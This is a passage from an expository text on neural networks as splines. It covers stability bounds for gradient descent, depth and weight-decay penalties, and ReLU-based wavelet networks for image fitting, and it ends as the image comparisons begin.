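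The bound rules out some solutions but does not show that the rest are stable. A network with only the single neuron and an output bias has a sharpness of about 6.5, even when its weights are scaled to minimize sharpness. Gradient descent can therefore settle at this solution only with step sizes below about 0.31, a third of what the bound allows.

Knots on data points make the loss non-differentiable. Mulayoff and colleagues proved a version of the result for this case with an extra term, which is small when the number of neurons beyond those the function needs is much smaller than N. They also trained two copies of a network identically until both were close to a minimum, then tripled the step size for one. Its loss jumped, and it settled at a different, smoother solution.

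### Why the bound is weak near the edge

A neuron whose knot is near the edge of the data is active on only a few points, all close to the knot. It barely affects the average that defines the sharpness, so it can have a large slope without raising the sharpness much. If it faces the other way, it is active on nearly all the data, but flipping it changes the function only by a linear term. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g(x) falls roughly like the cube of the distance to the edge. It is 0.14 at x = 0 and about 0.00017 at x = 0.9, so a bend at 0.9 has about 1/800 the weight of one at 0. Outside the data g is zero, and stability places no limit on the bends there.

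### Noisy data with one input

If the targets are noisy, a function that fits them exactly has to zigzag. With 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the function that connects the data points with straight lines changes slope by about 48 at a typical point, or about 4,700 in total. Weighted by g, the total is about 170, which the bound allows only for step sizes below 0.006. With 1,000 points, both the typical slope change and the number of points are ten times as large, so the limit on the step size is about 100 times smaller.

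Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that, whatever the width of the network, the step size must shrink like 1/N² for gradient descent to converge to a function that fits such noise exactly. With ordinary step sizes, any solution it converges to must miss some of the noise.

The bound can be extended to networks that do not fit the data exactly. The right side becomes 1/η − 1/2 + R·√(2L), where η is the step size, L is the training loss and R is the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input. The last term is needed because the remaining errors also contribute to the curvature of the loss and can make the loss flatter than the roughness of the learned function would suggest. The bound holds wherever the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if gradient descent has not converged. This matters because the sharpness often rises during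 training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a behavior called the edge of stability.

In the interior of the data, where g is bounded away from zero, a limit on the weighted total also limits the ordinary total variation of the slope. For evenly spread inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the interval. Qiao and colleagues proved that the mean squared error there is of order N^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate and the one that weight decay achieves. They compare it with a rate of N^(−2/3) for kernel methods, which is too pessimistic because smoothing splines, a kernel method, reach N^(−3/4) for the same class. Kernel methods are still slower than the stable networks.

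The result assumes that the trained network fits the noisy data in the interior at least as well as the true function does, and that its parameters stay bounded. The total slope change of the true function must also be at most of order 1/η plus the noise level. The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches such a network.

In one experiment, a network with 100 neurons learned a tent-shaped function from 30 points with noise of standard deviation 0.5. With step size η = 0.4 it learned a simple function with few pieces, and with η = 0.01 it fit the noise. The error was smallest at an intermediate step size, as it is for a smoothing spline at an intermediate smoothing parameter λ. At large step sizes, most knots ended up outside the range of the data, so the corresponding neurons were either off or linear over the data. This is one way gradient descent makes a wide network behave like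 a small one.

### Many inputs: neurons that are active on few points

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the bound for exact fits to networks with multiple input variables. It also proves that there are functions that stable networks cannot approximate at any fixed step size, although shallow ReLU networks in general can approximate every continuous function.

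Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, removed the requirement of an exact fit. The quantity that stability limits is a path norm in which every neuron has a weight g that depends on the direction and position of its crease. In terms of the Radon transform, it is the representation cost with each hyperplane weighted by g. For inputs spread evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions, a neuron with unit input weights and bias t has a weight of order

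(1 − |t|)^(d+2).

The exponent follows from the geometry of the ball. A hyperplane at distance t from the centre cuts off a cap of height 1 − t, which contains a fraction of the data of order (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). The weight is the square of this fraction times the average distance from the cap's points to the hyperplane, which is of order 1 − t. With ten inputs and a bias of 0.9, the weight is about 10^(−12) of its value at the centre. The weighted norm that Li, Shi and Zhou studied for interpolation reduced such a neuron's contribution to the norm only to a thousandth.

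A high-dimensional ball has room for a huge number of separate caps, and a network can place one neuron on each. If the caps have height ε and each neuron rises to 1 at the tip of its cap, about ε^(−(d−1)/2) caps fit around the ball. Each neuron adds only about ε^(d+1) to the network's complexity measure, so the total is tiny when ε is small. If each neuron's sign is chosen at random, any method needs data in every cap to learn the signs, but a cap contains only about N·ε^((d+1)/2) data points. When ε is of order N^(−2/(d+1)), this is about one point, and the noise hides the sign. The squared error is then of the order of the caps' total volume, which is about ε.

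This argument gives the lower bound of Liang, Qiao and colleagues. If d is at least 2, no method has a worst-case squared error that falls faster than N^(−2/(d+1)) over the functions that the weighted norm admits. For one input, a different construction gives N^(−1/2). Their upper bound, for stable solutions that fit every data point at least as well as the true function does, is N^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the exponent r for each of these rates N^(−r), and for the rate under weight decay for functions of bounded representation cost.

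| | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay at the global minimiser | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Best possible over the weighted class | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Proven for stable solutions | 0.36 | 0.05 |

With ten inputs, halving the error takes 3.4 times as much data under weight decay and at least 45 times as much at the best rate for the weighted class. The one-input figures include the edges of the data, so they are lower than the 4/5 that Qiao and colleagues report.

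The lower bound covers all the solutions that stability permits, so it does not prove that gradient descent ends at a bad one, but experiments suggest that it often does. Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function with ten inputs. With step size η = 0.9 and no penalty, each neuron ended up active on at most 10% of the data but kept large weights, which they call neural shattering. The error against the true function was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and η = 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

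They also varied the number of inputs from one to five and the number of samples from 32 to 512. Without weight decay, the exponent of the error fell to about 0.1 at five inputs, but with weight decay it stayed above 0.5. In both experiments, the runs with weight decay used a much smaller step size, so the comparison changes both weight decay and step size. A linear target also suits weight decay, which can drive every bend to zero.

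### The shape of the data

Data spread evenly over a ball is a hard case for stability, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues studied other distributions in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025). In one family, the fraction of data within ε of the surface is of order ε^α, where α = 1 behaves like the uniform ball and a smaller α puts more data near the surface. In the worst case, the difference between training error and error on new data shrinks no faster than N^(−2α/(d−1+2α)). With ten inputs (d = 10), this bound is N^(−0.53) for α = 5, N^(−0.18) for α = 1 and N^(−0.02) for α = 0.1.

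If all inputs lie exactly on the sphere, stability gives no protection. Each data point can then be cut off from the others by a hyperplane, so a network can use one neuron per point, active only there and scaled to produce that point's target. If the output weights are 1 or −1, changing one neuron's parameters affects one output out of N, and the sharpness is at most

1 + (D² + 2)/N,

where D is the largest absolute target. With 1,000 random targets of 1 or −1, this is 1.003, so a network that has memorised them is stable for step sizes up to about 1.99. With one input, by contrast, only the two outermost points can be cut off in this way, and an exact fit to noise has a sharpness of order N².

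Low-dimensional structure in the data makes memorisation harder. If the data lie on a few flat pieces of dimension m within a space of d dimensions, a neuron responds to differences between points in the same piece only through the part of its weight vector that lies along that piece. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that the difference between training and test error then falls at least as fast as N^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, for any d. For data on lines (m = 1), the guaranteed rate is N^(−1/6), which is still slow because halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data.

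The proof uses the half-space depth of a point, which is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. A neuron that bends at a deep point must be active on a substantial share of the data, so stability limits its size. At shallow points, the proof assumes the worst possible error and relies on such points being few. This makes the bounds loose, since the true error there may be much smaller.

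In experiments with 50 inputs and noise variance 1, a network trained on data from a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 against the true function, compared with 0.07 for a network trained on data from 20 lines. Most neurons in the sphere network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the network trained on lines were active on 10% to 40%. For data on 20 lines, the error fell with N at almost the same rate with 10 inputs as with 500.

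An experiment with the MNIST images of handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 images and on 30,000 Gaussian inputs, with targets from the same function plus noise. The network trained on Gaussian inputs soon fitted the noise, but the one trained on images did not fit it for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors were largest on images of low depth. The theorem doesn't cover this case because images don't lie exactly on flat pieces.

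### Classification with the logistic loss

The limit on sharpness is useful for the squared loss because that loss has constant curvature in the network's output. Classification usually uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is 1 or −1. Its curvature in f is at most 1/4 and shrinks like e^(−|f|) as |f| grows, so confident predictions on the training data make the loss flat even when the network is wrong about new data.

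In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) built a network that fits any labels at N evenly spaced points by outputting γ or −γ at each point. Its sharpness is at most of order (N²γ + 1)·e^(−γ). For N = 100 and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004. For fixed N, it tends to zero as γ grows, so a network can memorise random labels and be arbitrarily flat.

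Stability still helps where the classifier is unsure. Qiao and Wang proved that low sharpness again bounds a weighted total variation of the slope between the leftmost and rightmost points with uncertain predictions. To rule out overconfident networks, they assume that the loss on new data approaches the best possible value, however slowly, as N grows. This assumption holds if the parameter norm grows more slowly than N, the outputs are bounded, and the training loss is below that of the true function. Under it, the excess loss falls at least as fast as N^(−2/5) in the interior of the region where the true function is uncertain.

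They call this rate near-optimal, but a sharper bound may be possible. When outputs are bounded, the excess logistic loss is of the same order as the squared error of f, and the best rate for that error in this class is N^(−4/5). In their simulations with 80 to 400 points, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the flat solutions that memorise the data, especially with more data, and the theory does not yet explain why.

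### Gradient descent and the penalised spline problem

Gradient descent without a penalty only partly reproduces the effect of weight decay. When the input weights start large, it minimises squared curvature and gives a different function. When they start smaller, the knots gather at data points and the function can come close to straight lines between neighbouring points, but nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises ∫|f″| in this case. Williams and colleagues point to a proof for infinitely wide networks in the adaptive regime, but that proof requires adding the penalty to the loss.

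The step size acts more like λ, since a larger η forces a smaller weighted total variation, but it sets an upper limit on this variation instead of minimising it. Any function below the limit is allowed, including the cubic spline in the four-point example, and the initial weights can still influence which one training reaches. With one input, this limit is enough to match the penalised problem's error rate away from the edges of the data. With many inputs, a large step size, unlike a penalty on the weights, does not limit neurons that are active on only a few points.

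## Deep networks: what stacking layers adds to the spline picture

In a shallow network, each neuron creases the function along a whole hyperplane. In a deep network, neurons in one layer take the outputs of the previous layer as inputs, so their creases can change direction or stop. Below, L is the number of layers of weights, which is 2 for a shallow network and increases by 1 with each additional hidden layer.

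A ReLU network of any depth computes a continuous piecewise linear function, because sums and compositions of such functions are continuous and piecewise linear too. Conversely, a deep enough network can compute every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) collects the known bounds on the depth this takes. One hidden layer is enough for one input, and two are enough for two to eleven inputs. Nobody knows of a function, with any number of inputs, that needs more than two hidden layers.

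The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x1| − |x2|) has infinite representation cost for shallow networks. A network with two hidden layers can represent it with five neurons. Four compute |x1| + |x2|, and the fifth applies a ReLU to 1 minus that sum. After balancing the weights across layers, their squares add up to about 7.6.

### Layers as maxima of affine functions

*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) gives the best-known spline description of deep networks. It uses max-affine splines, which are maxima of several affine functions. For example, max(0, x − 1, 2x − 3) joins the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines. Its knots are at x = 1 and x = 2, where the largest of the three affine functions changes. Replacing 2x − 3 with 2x − 3.5 moves the second knot to 2.5, so the slopes and offsets determine the knots. Every convex piecewise linear function is a max-affine spline.

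The ReLU of a weighted sum is the maximum of two affine functions, 0 and w·x − b. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block of an image, is a maximum of several affine functions. One layer of a network is therefore a list of such maxima, called max-affine splines, and a deep network is a composition of these lists. The composition need not be convex, because weights can be negative. This description also covers convolutional and residual networks.

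For a given input, one affine function attains each maximum, so the network computes A·x + B, where A and B are the same for all inputs in the same region. In a classifier, each row of A acts as a template for one class, and the class's score is the inner product of the template with the image, plus an offset. Balestriero and Baraniuk added a penalty term to the training loss to push the templates of different classes towards being perpendicular. This improved accuracy on three standard image data sets without changing the architecture.

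Researchers still use this spline description; *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, reviews it as background. But it holds for every setting of the weights, including random weights and weights that memorise random labels, so it gives the form of the function without determining which spline the network learns.

### Composition multiplies the number of pieces

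The tent map T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces one complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of tents. Composing m copies of T gives 2^(m−1) tents, with 2^m straight pieces of slope ±2^m and 2^m − 1 knots inside the interval. A ReLU network with m hidden layers of two neurons each computes this function. Telgarsky made this example well known in 2016.

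A linear spline needs at least 2^m − 1 knots even to approximate the sawtooth with error below 1/2 everywhere. It must lie above 1/2 at each peak and below 1/2 at each valley, so it changes direction at least that many times, and each change needs a knot. For m = 10, the deep network has 20 neurons and the spline has at least 1,023 knots.

Composed tents also help with ordinary smooth functions. On the interval from 0 to 1,

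x(1 − x) = T(x)/4 + T(T(x))/16 + T(T(T(x)))/64 + …,

and the error after m terms is at most 1/4^(m+1). A deep network computes each term from the one before, so it needs only a few neurons per layer. Ten terms give an error of about 2.4·10^(−7). A linear spline with its knots in the best possible places needs 724 pieces for the same accuracy.

Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, made the comparison at equal numbers of parameters. They argued that a network should be compared with another method that adapts to the function, such as a spline with free knots, because a fixed grid is too weak a baseline. For functions of one input, they proved that deep networks of a fixed width can reproduce every free-knot linear spline with at most a constant factor more parameters. Deep networks therefore never do much worse than free-knot splines,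 and they do far better on some classes of functions, including self-similar ones like the series above. These results concern the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

### Imitating wavelets

A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, since u·v = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2. It can use products to build polynomials, and polynomials to build B-splines, which are smooth, piecewise-polynomial bumps that are zero outside a short interval. The number of layers needed for an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε). With several inputs, the network can multiply one-input bumps to get a bump confined to a small box, which shallow networks represent inefficiently.

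Suzuki (2019) used this construction in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning in Besov and Mixed Smooth Besov Spaces*. Besov spaces have indices s and p, and Donoho and Johnstone analysed wavelet shrinkage on them. A function in a Besov space can be approximated by a sum of K B-splines of various widths, whose positions depend on the function. A deep network can closely approximate that sum with on the order of K·log K weights. Suzuki proved that a deep network fitted to N noisy samples has a squared error of order N^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for d inputs, and wavelet shrinkage also achieves it for one input.

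Practitioners would not train the network in this theorem. It has the smallest squared error among all networks with a prescribed depth, width and number of nonzero weights, and the right values for these depend on the smoothness s.

### Weight decay in parallel networks

Zhang and Wang replaced the prescribed sparsity with ordinary weight decay in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022). They studied parallel networks, which feed the same input to many separate L-layer subnetworks and add up their outputs.

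Their starting point is the balancing argument, applied to L layers instead of two. Suppose the sizes of a subnetwork's L layers, each measured as the square root of its sum of squared weights, multiply to c. The sum of all squared weights is then smallest when the layers have equal size, and it equals L·c^(2/L). The subnetwork computes c times a function whose layers all have size 1. Weight decay on the whole network is therefore a penalty on the coefficients c1, c2, … of these normalised functions:

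L·(|c1|^(2/L) + |c2|^(2/L) + …).

This is an ℓp penalty with p = 2/L. Nakhleh and Nowak imposed this kind of penalty on shallow networks by changing the training objective, but here it comes from plain weight decay. The coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same ℓ1 norm, and the table shows their sums of squared weights.

| Layers L | Exponent 2/L | Coefficients (1, 1) | Coefficients (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
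| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 20 | 1/10 | 40 | 21.4 |

With two layers, weight decay penalises using one subnetwork and using several equally, and with more layers it favours using one. As the number of layers L grows, the penalty divided by L approaches the number of active subnetworks. Zhang and Wang proved that a parallel network at the global minimiser comes close to the best possible rates on Besov spaces when only the strength of the weight decay is tuned. The remaining gap in the exponent shrinks exponentially with depth.

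The penalty favors fewer subnetworks, not fewer knots. In the four-point example, the single neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5) has a penalty of 5.66 at L = 4. If two subnetworks compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), the penalty is 8. But one subnetwork can compute both by passing x through one neuron in each of the first two hidden layers, without clipping it because all the inputs are at least 0, and splitting into two neurons in the third. Its squared weights also add up to 5.66, so the two functions again have the same penalty.

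### Weight decay in fully connected networks

Ongie and Parhi analysed the standard architecture, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. They define a network's cost as the sum of its squared weights, excluding biases, divided by L, and write R for the representation cost of a function.

One of their bounds limits the slope of a function with cost R to at most R^(L/2) at every depth L. Every function through the four points has a slope of at least 2 somewhere between (2, 1) and (3, 3), so its cost is at least 2^(2/L). Every solution that tied at L = 2, including the one with nine neurons, achieves this cost if x passes through single neurons up to the last hidden layer, as above. So with one input and one output, adding layers does not make weight decay choose the sparsest of these splines.

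Depth changes the geometry when the network has several outputs. Doubling a function multiplies the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent it by 2^(2/L), since each of the L layers has to grow only by a factor of 2^(1/L). Raising this sum to the power L/2 gives a quantity that doubles with the function, as a norm does. For L above 2, this quantity satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, which makes it a quasi-norm.

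The functions (max(0, x1), 0) and (0, max(0, x2)) of two inputs x1 and x2 illustrate the failure. Each has cost 1, because one neuron per layer with weights of 1 is enough. Two chains of neurons side by side produce their average, (max(0, x1)/2, max(0, x2)/2), at a cost of 2·(1/2)^(2/L), which is 1 for L = 2 and 1.41 for L = 4. This is the lowest possible cost. Ongie and Parhi proved that, for a function with cost R, the product of the two largest singular values of its matrix of derivatives is at most (R/2)^L. Where both inputs are positive, these singular values are both 1/2 for the average, so R is at least 2·(1/2)^(2/L).

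At L = 4, the set of functions with cost at most 1 therefore contains both functions but not their midpoint, so it is not convex, like an ℓp ball with p below 1. Ongie and Parhi proved that the set is nonconvex for every L above 2 if there are at least two inputs and two outputs. They leave open whether some true norm is always within a constant factor of the quasi-norm.

They also proved a representer theorem for weight decay at any depth. For N data points, some network with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer minimises the loss plus λ·R over the whole function space. If every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, any network that globally minimises the weight-decay objective is also a solution. The N² bound is much larger than the N − 2 neurons that suffice for one input and one hidden layer. With 100 data points, it is 10,000 neurons per layer rather than 98.

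At great depth, the penalty depends mainly on how many dimensions a function needs. For deep networks without activation functions, it approaches the rank of the matrix that the network computes. For ReLU networks, Jacot showed that the limit lies between two generalisations of rank, both of which equal 1 for every non-constant piecewise linear function with one output. Even with one input, a shallow network of path norm M can be converted into a deep one with penalty M^(2/L). At L = 20, path norms of 2 and 2,000 give penalties of at most 1.07 and 2.14, so the penalty only weakly distinguishes a simple function from a very rough one.

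### Splines composed layer by layer

A penalty closer to the spline theorem treats each layer as a separate function. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, consider compositions of several functions, each with several inputs and outputs, and penalise the sum of their Radon-domain norms. Each norm is the path norm of one layer plus a penalty on its linear part. They prove that a solution exists in which every function in the composition is a shallow ReLU network with a skip connection.

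The proof passes the data through any solution and records each layer's inputs and outputs. Each layer must be a least-norm interpolant of these values, since otherwise replacing it with one would lower the penalty without changing the network's outputs on the data. The representer theorem for shallow networks then applies to each layer separately.

The solution has linear bottlenecks, an architecture that engineers already use. Each layer's neurons feed the next layer through a smaller set of linear units. With 100 data points and 10 linear units after each layer, the theorem allows up to 1,000 neurons per layer. At that width, the 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix between two layers has rank at most 10, so two thin matrices with 20,000 entries in total can replace its million entries.

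The optimisation problem in the theorem is over lists of layers rather than functions, because different lists can compose to the same function. Its penalty differs slightly from standard weight decay. Like the shallow theorems, this one covers only global minimisers.

### A norm under which depth adds almost nothing

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure a deep ReLU network by its path norm. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, then add up the products. The norm of a function is the smallest path norm with which networks of depth L can represent it, including limits of ever wider networks. At L = 2 this is essentially the path norm of a shallow network, except that biases and linear functions also count.

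For functions of a single input between −1 and 1, they proved that depth reduces this norm by at most a factor of 2, however many layers the network has. A function with norm 1 at any depth has norm at most 2 as a shallow network, so its slope changes by at most 2 in total.

The factor 2 is the best possible. Take 0.1·max(0, x + 0.5) − 0.9·max(0, x − 0.5), which has norm at most 1. It rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, then falls and crosses zero at x = 0.625. Applying one more ReLU sets the negative part to zero, which creates a third knot at the crossing. The slope changes have sizes 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so a shallow network needs a norm of at least 1.8, while a network with one more layer still needs at most 1. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.99 brings the ratio close to 2.

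Nakhleh and Nowak show that further layers cannot accumulate more such gains. They take the total slope change and add a term for the straight line at each end of the interval. This sum is at most 2 for the linear functions that enter the first layer. Applying a ReLU never increases it, and neither does taking a weighted sum if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so it stays at or below 2 in every layer. The shallow norm is never larger than this sum, so it is also at most 2 at any depth.

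With many inputs, the same bound holds along every line through the centre of the unit ball, so no function of moderate norm can oscillate quickly in any direction. Depth still adds functions, such as the pyramid, which has a finite norm only once there are two hidden layers. Beyond a few examples like this, nobody knows which functions the deeper classes add.

This norm is well suited to guarantees about new data. Nakhleh and Nowak bound how well networks of norm 1 can match random signs at N points by a quantity of order √((L + log d)/N), which grows slowly with depth and doesn't depend on width. The norm is less effective than weight decay at switching neurons off. In their representer theorem the first hidden layer can need up to N^(L−1) neurons, compared with N² under weight decay.

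### The same function at different prices

Composed tents seem to contradict the result for one input, since depth represents them much more efficiently. Comparing what ten composed tents require with what the linear spline for the same function requires shows where the difference arises.

| Measure | Ten composed tents | One linear spline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 | 1,023 |
| Sum of squared weights | 286 | 4.2 million |
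| Sum of the layers' norms | 60 | 2.1 million |
| Path norm | at least 1.05 million | 2.1 million |

Doubling every weight in an 11-layer network and scaling the biases to match multiplies its output by 2^11 = 2,048, but the sum of squared weights by only 4. Weight decay and Parhi and Nowak's layered penalty therefore penalize amplification that builds up from layer to layer only weakly. The path norm grows by a factor of 2,048, as the function does.

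The tents depend on this amplification. Each tent stretches an interval of length 1/2 to length 1 before the next one folds it. If we halve the height of the tents, their outputs stay between 0 and 1/2, where the next tent returns its input unchanged, so composing any number of them gives a single tent of height 1/2.

Ongie and Parhi's results are therefore compatible with Nakhleh and Nowak's. Ongie and Parhi describe what ordinary weight decay penalises, while Nakhleh and Nowak describe what repeated ReLUs contribute when the penalty counts amplification in full. Earlier proofs that depth helps concern weight decay. Parkinson and colleagues showed in 2024 that some functions of d inputs need a sum of squared weights that is exponential in d with two layers but only polynomial in d with three.

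### Deep networks and kernels on composed functions

The sawtooth's small layered norm suggests that a deep network could learn it from few samples. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares networks with the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks in the kernel regime. For functions on a circle, this kernel's squared norm is proportional to the integral of the squared slope, whatever the network's depth. Composing m tents gives a wave of frequency 2^(m−1), whose squared kernel norm grows like 4^m. The same function has a norm of at most 6m in the layered norm of Parhi and Nowak.

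From these costs they derived that kernel regression needs on the order of 4^m samples, whereas the best method for networks of this size needs between m³ and m⁴, up to logarithms. At m = 12, ignoring constants, that is 17 million samples against at most about 21,000. The kernel estimate looks too high, because the proof bounds the error for the worst function with the same kernel norm rather than for the sawtooth itself. By the reasoning used for smoothing splines, kernel regression needs a number of samples proportional to 1/P to keep a wave of period P while leaving a fixed share of the noise, which here means 2^m. That number would still grow exponentially, but it would exceed m⁴ only beyond m = 16.

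Gradient descent did not achieve this advantage in experiments by Ganguli and Constantinescu. They varied the width, depth, architecture and optimiser, but none of their networks recovered the sawtooth for m of about five or more. Their loss stayed near 1/12, the same as that of a network that always predicts the average.

They therefore demonstrated the gap on a different target, the product of four of 30 inputs that are each 1 or −1. With 10,000 samples, a trained network reached an error of about 3·10^(−7), while the kernel's error stayed near 1, the error of predicting zero. That network had only two layers of weights, so the experiment shows the benefit of finding the few relevant inputs, not of depth. On smooth cosine targets with 5,000 samples, the kernel was more accurate, reaching an error near 10^(−11) against 10^(−7) for the network.

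### Training the activation functions

In all of these networks, the ReLU is fixed and training adjusts the weights. Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, asks which activation functions would be best if training could choose a separate one for every neuron. The training objective penalizes the total slope change of each activation function, which is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a ReLU. Unser also fixes the length of every weight vector at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by scaling down the activation functions and scaling up the weights.

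The best activation functions can then be linear splines whose knots are learned during training. On M training points, each activation function receives only M numbers, so the spline theorem for one input applies to it. With the rest of the network fixed, a linear spline with at most M − 2 knots can replace it without changing the outputs on the training data or raising the penalty. The network is still a deep ReLU network, with several ReLUs sharing the same input weights.

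For the composed tents, such a network needs one neuron per layer, with the tent as its activation function. Each tent has a total slope change of 4, so the total for ten tents is 40. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, go further by putting a trained one-input function, usually a B-spline expansion, on every connection, so the neurons only sum their inputs.

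## Fitting an image with a network: neurons shaped as spline wavelets

A network can store an image as a function that takes a pixel's two coordinates and returns its brightness. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the image. Researchers call such a network an implicit neural representation. It accepts any coordinates, including points between the pixels. It can also learn from indirect data such as a CT scan, if the loss compares the real scan with a simulated scan of the network's image.

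Plain ReLU networks fit images badly. They learn slow variations in brightness first and fine detail much later, so the picture stays blurred for a long time. The cause is the dictionary of atoms, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed for shallow networks in *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies*.

### Two dictionaries for the same splines

If a network has one input between −1 and 1, fixed knots, and only its output weights are trained, its ReLUs can produce the same linear splines as hat functions, up to a constant. A hat function rises from 0 at one knot to 1 at the next, then falls back to 0 at the one after. Gradient descent fits a function at very different speeds depending on whether the network uses ReLUs or hat functions.

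The speed of gradient descent depends on how much the atoms overlap. Each entry of the Gram matrix is the integral of the product of two atoms. Gradient descent reduces the error along each eigenvector of this matrix at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

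Two ReLUs with knots at 0 and 0.1, scaled to norm 1, have an inner product of 0.996. For n evenly spaced ReLUs, the condition number of the Gram matrix grows at least as fast as n⁴. A hat function overlaps only with its two neighbours, and with evenly spaced knots the condition number is at most 6 for any n.

For ReLUs, the eigenvectors are close to sine and cosine waves, and the k-th eigenvalue falls like 1/k⁴. By the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, a wave with about five cycles across the interval needs some 64,000 times as many training steps as the slowest-varying pattern. Fine detail also requires large weights that almost cancel. With knots 0.01 apart, for example, a single hat function is a sum of three ReLUs with output weights 100, −200 and 100.

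Rounding errors can limit accuracy even without gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues solved the least-squares problem directly for arctan(25x), which rises steeply near zero. In single precision, the mean squared error was 1.4·10^(−4) with 1,000 evenly spaced ReLUs and 1.3·10^(−10) with 1,000 evenly spaced hat functions. With only 100 ReLUs it was 9.6·10^(−5), so the extra neurons had not helped. In double precision, ReLUs and hat functions did equally well. For two inputs, as in an image, Zhang and colleagues estimate that fixed ReLUs in single precision resolve only about ten wave patterns in each direction, however wide the network.

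Bad conditioning helps when the data are noisy, because noise consists largely of fast wiggles. On 1,000 noisy samples, a fit with 1,000 hat functions had a mean squared error of 0.059, compared with 0.0035 for a ReLU network trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

### Seven ReLUs make a wavelet

Shenouda, Zhou and Nowak (2024), in *ReLUs Are Sufficient for Learning Implicit Neural Representations*, kept the ReLUs but tied them together in groups of seven. With r(t) = max(0, t), each group computes

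ψ(t) = (1/6)·[r(t) − 8r(t − 0.5) + 23r(t − 1) − 32r(t − 1.5) + 23r(t − 2) − 8r(t − 2.5) + r(t − 3)].

This is a second-order B-spline wavelet, a linear spline that is zero outside the interval from 0 to 3. At the knots its values are 0, 1/12, −1/2, 5/6, −1/2, 1/12 and 0, so it has a central peak with a dip on each side. It has two vanishing moments, one more than the Haar wavelet.

The seven ReLUs share one set of trained weights, so the group acts as a single neuron v·ψ(w·x − b). With two inputs, this neuron is a ridgelet, a striped pattern across the image. Training adjusts its direction, position and width.

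Shenouda and colleagues proved that the condition number stays bounded for a one-input dictionary of such wavelets at widths that halve from one level to the next. Wavelets of different widths are exactly orthogonal. Two neighbours of the same width have an inner product of 0.185 after scaling to length 1, the next neighbours have −0.019, and all others have zero. The eigenvalues therefore lie between 0.59 and 1.41, and the condition number is at most 2.4 for any number of neurons. (At fine widths, the theorem's wavelets fill only the left third of the interval, but the proof also works for a list that fills all of it.)

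The theorem describes an ideal arrangement that training may not produce. Two wavelet neurons with almost the same width and position are as redundant as two neighbouring ReLUs. In a one-input experiment, however, the wavelet network stayed well conditioned throughout training and converged faster than the ReLU network.

They also proved that, between −1 and 1, any ReLU network equals a wavelet network with the same number of neurons, because 24·ψ(t/4) = max(0, t) for t up to 2. The proof stretches the wavelet until only its first straight piece falls inside the interval. The neurons then act as ReLUs and are just as badly conditioned, so the advantage depends on keeping the wavelets narrow.

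### Tests on images

Shenouda and colleagues compared their network with three established designs. SIREN uses a sine as its activation function, and WIRE uses a Gabor wavelet, a wave that fades out on both sides. The third is a ReLU network that first converts the coordinates into Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of many frequencies. All networks had three hidden layers, and each ran with tuned settings in five random trials. The comparison used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

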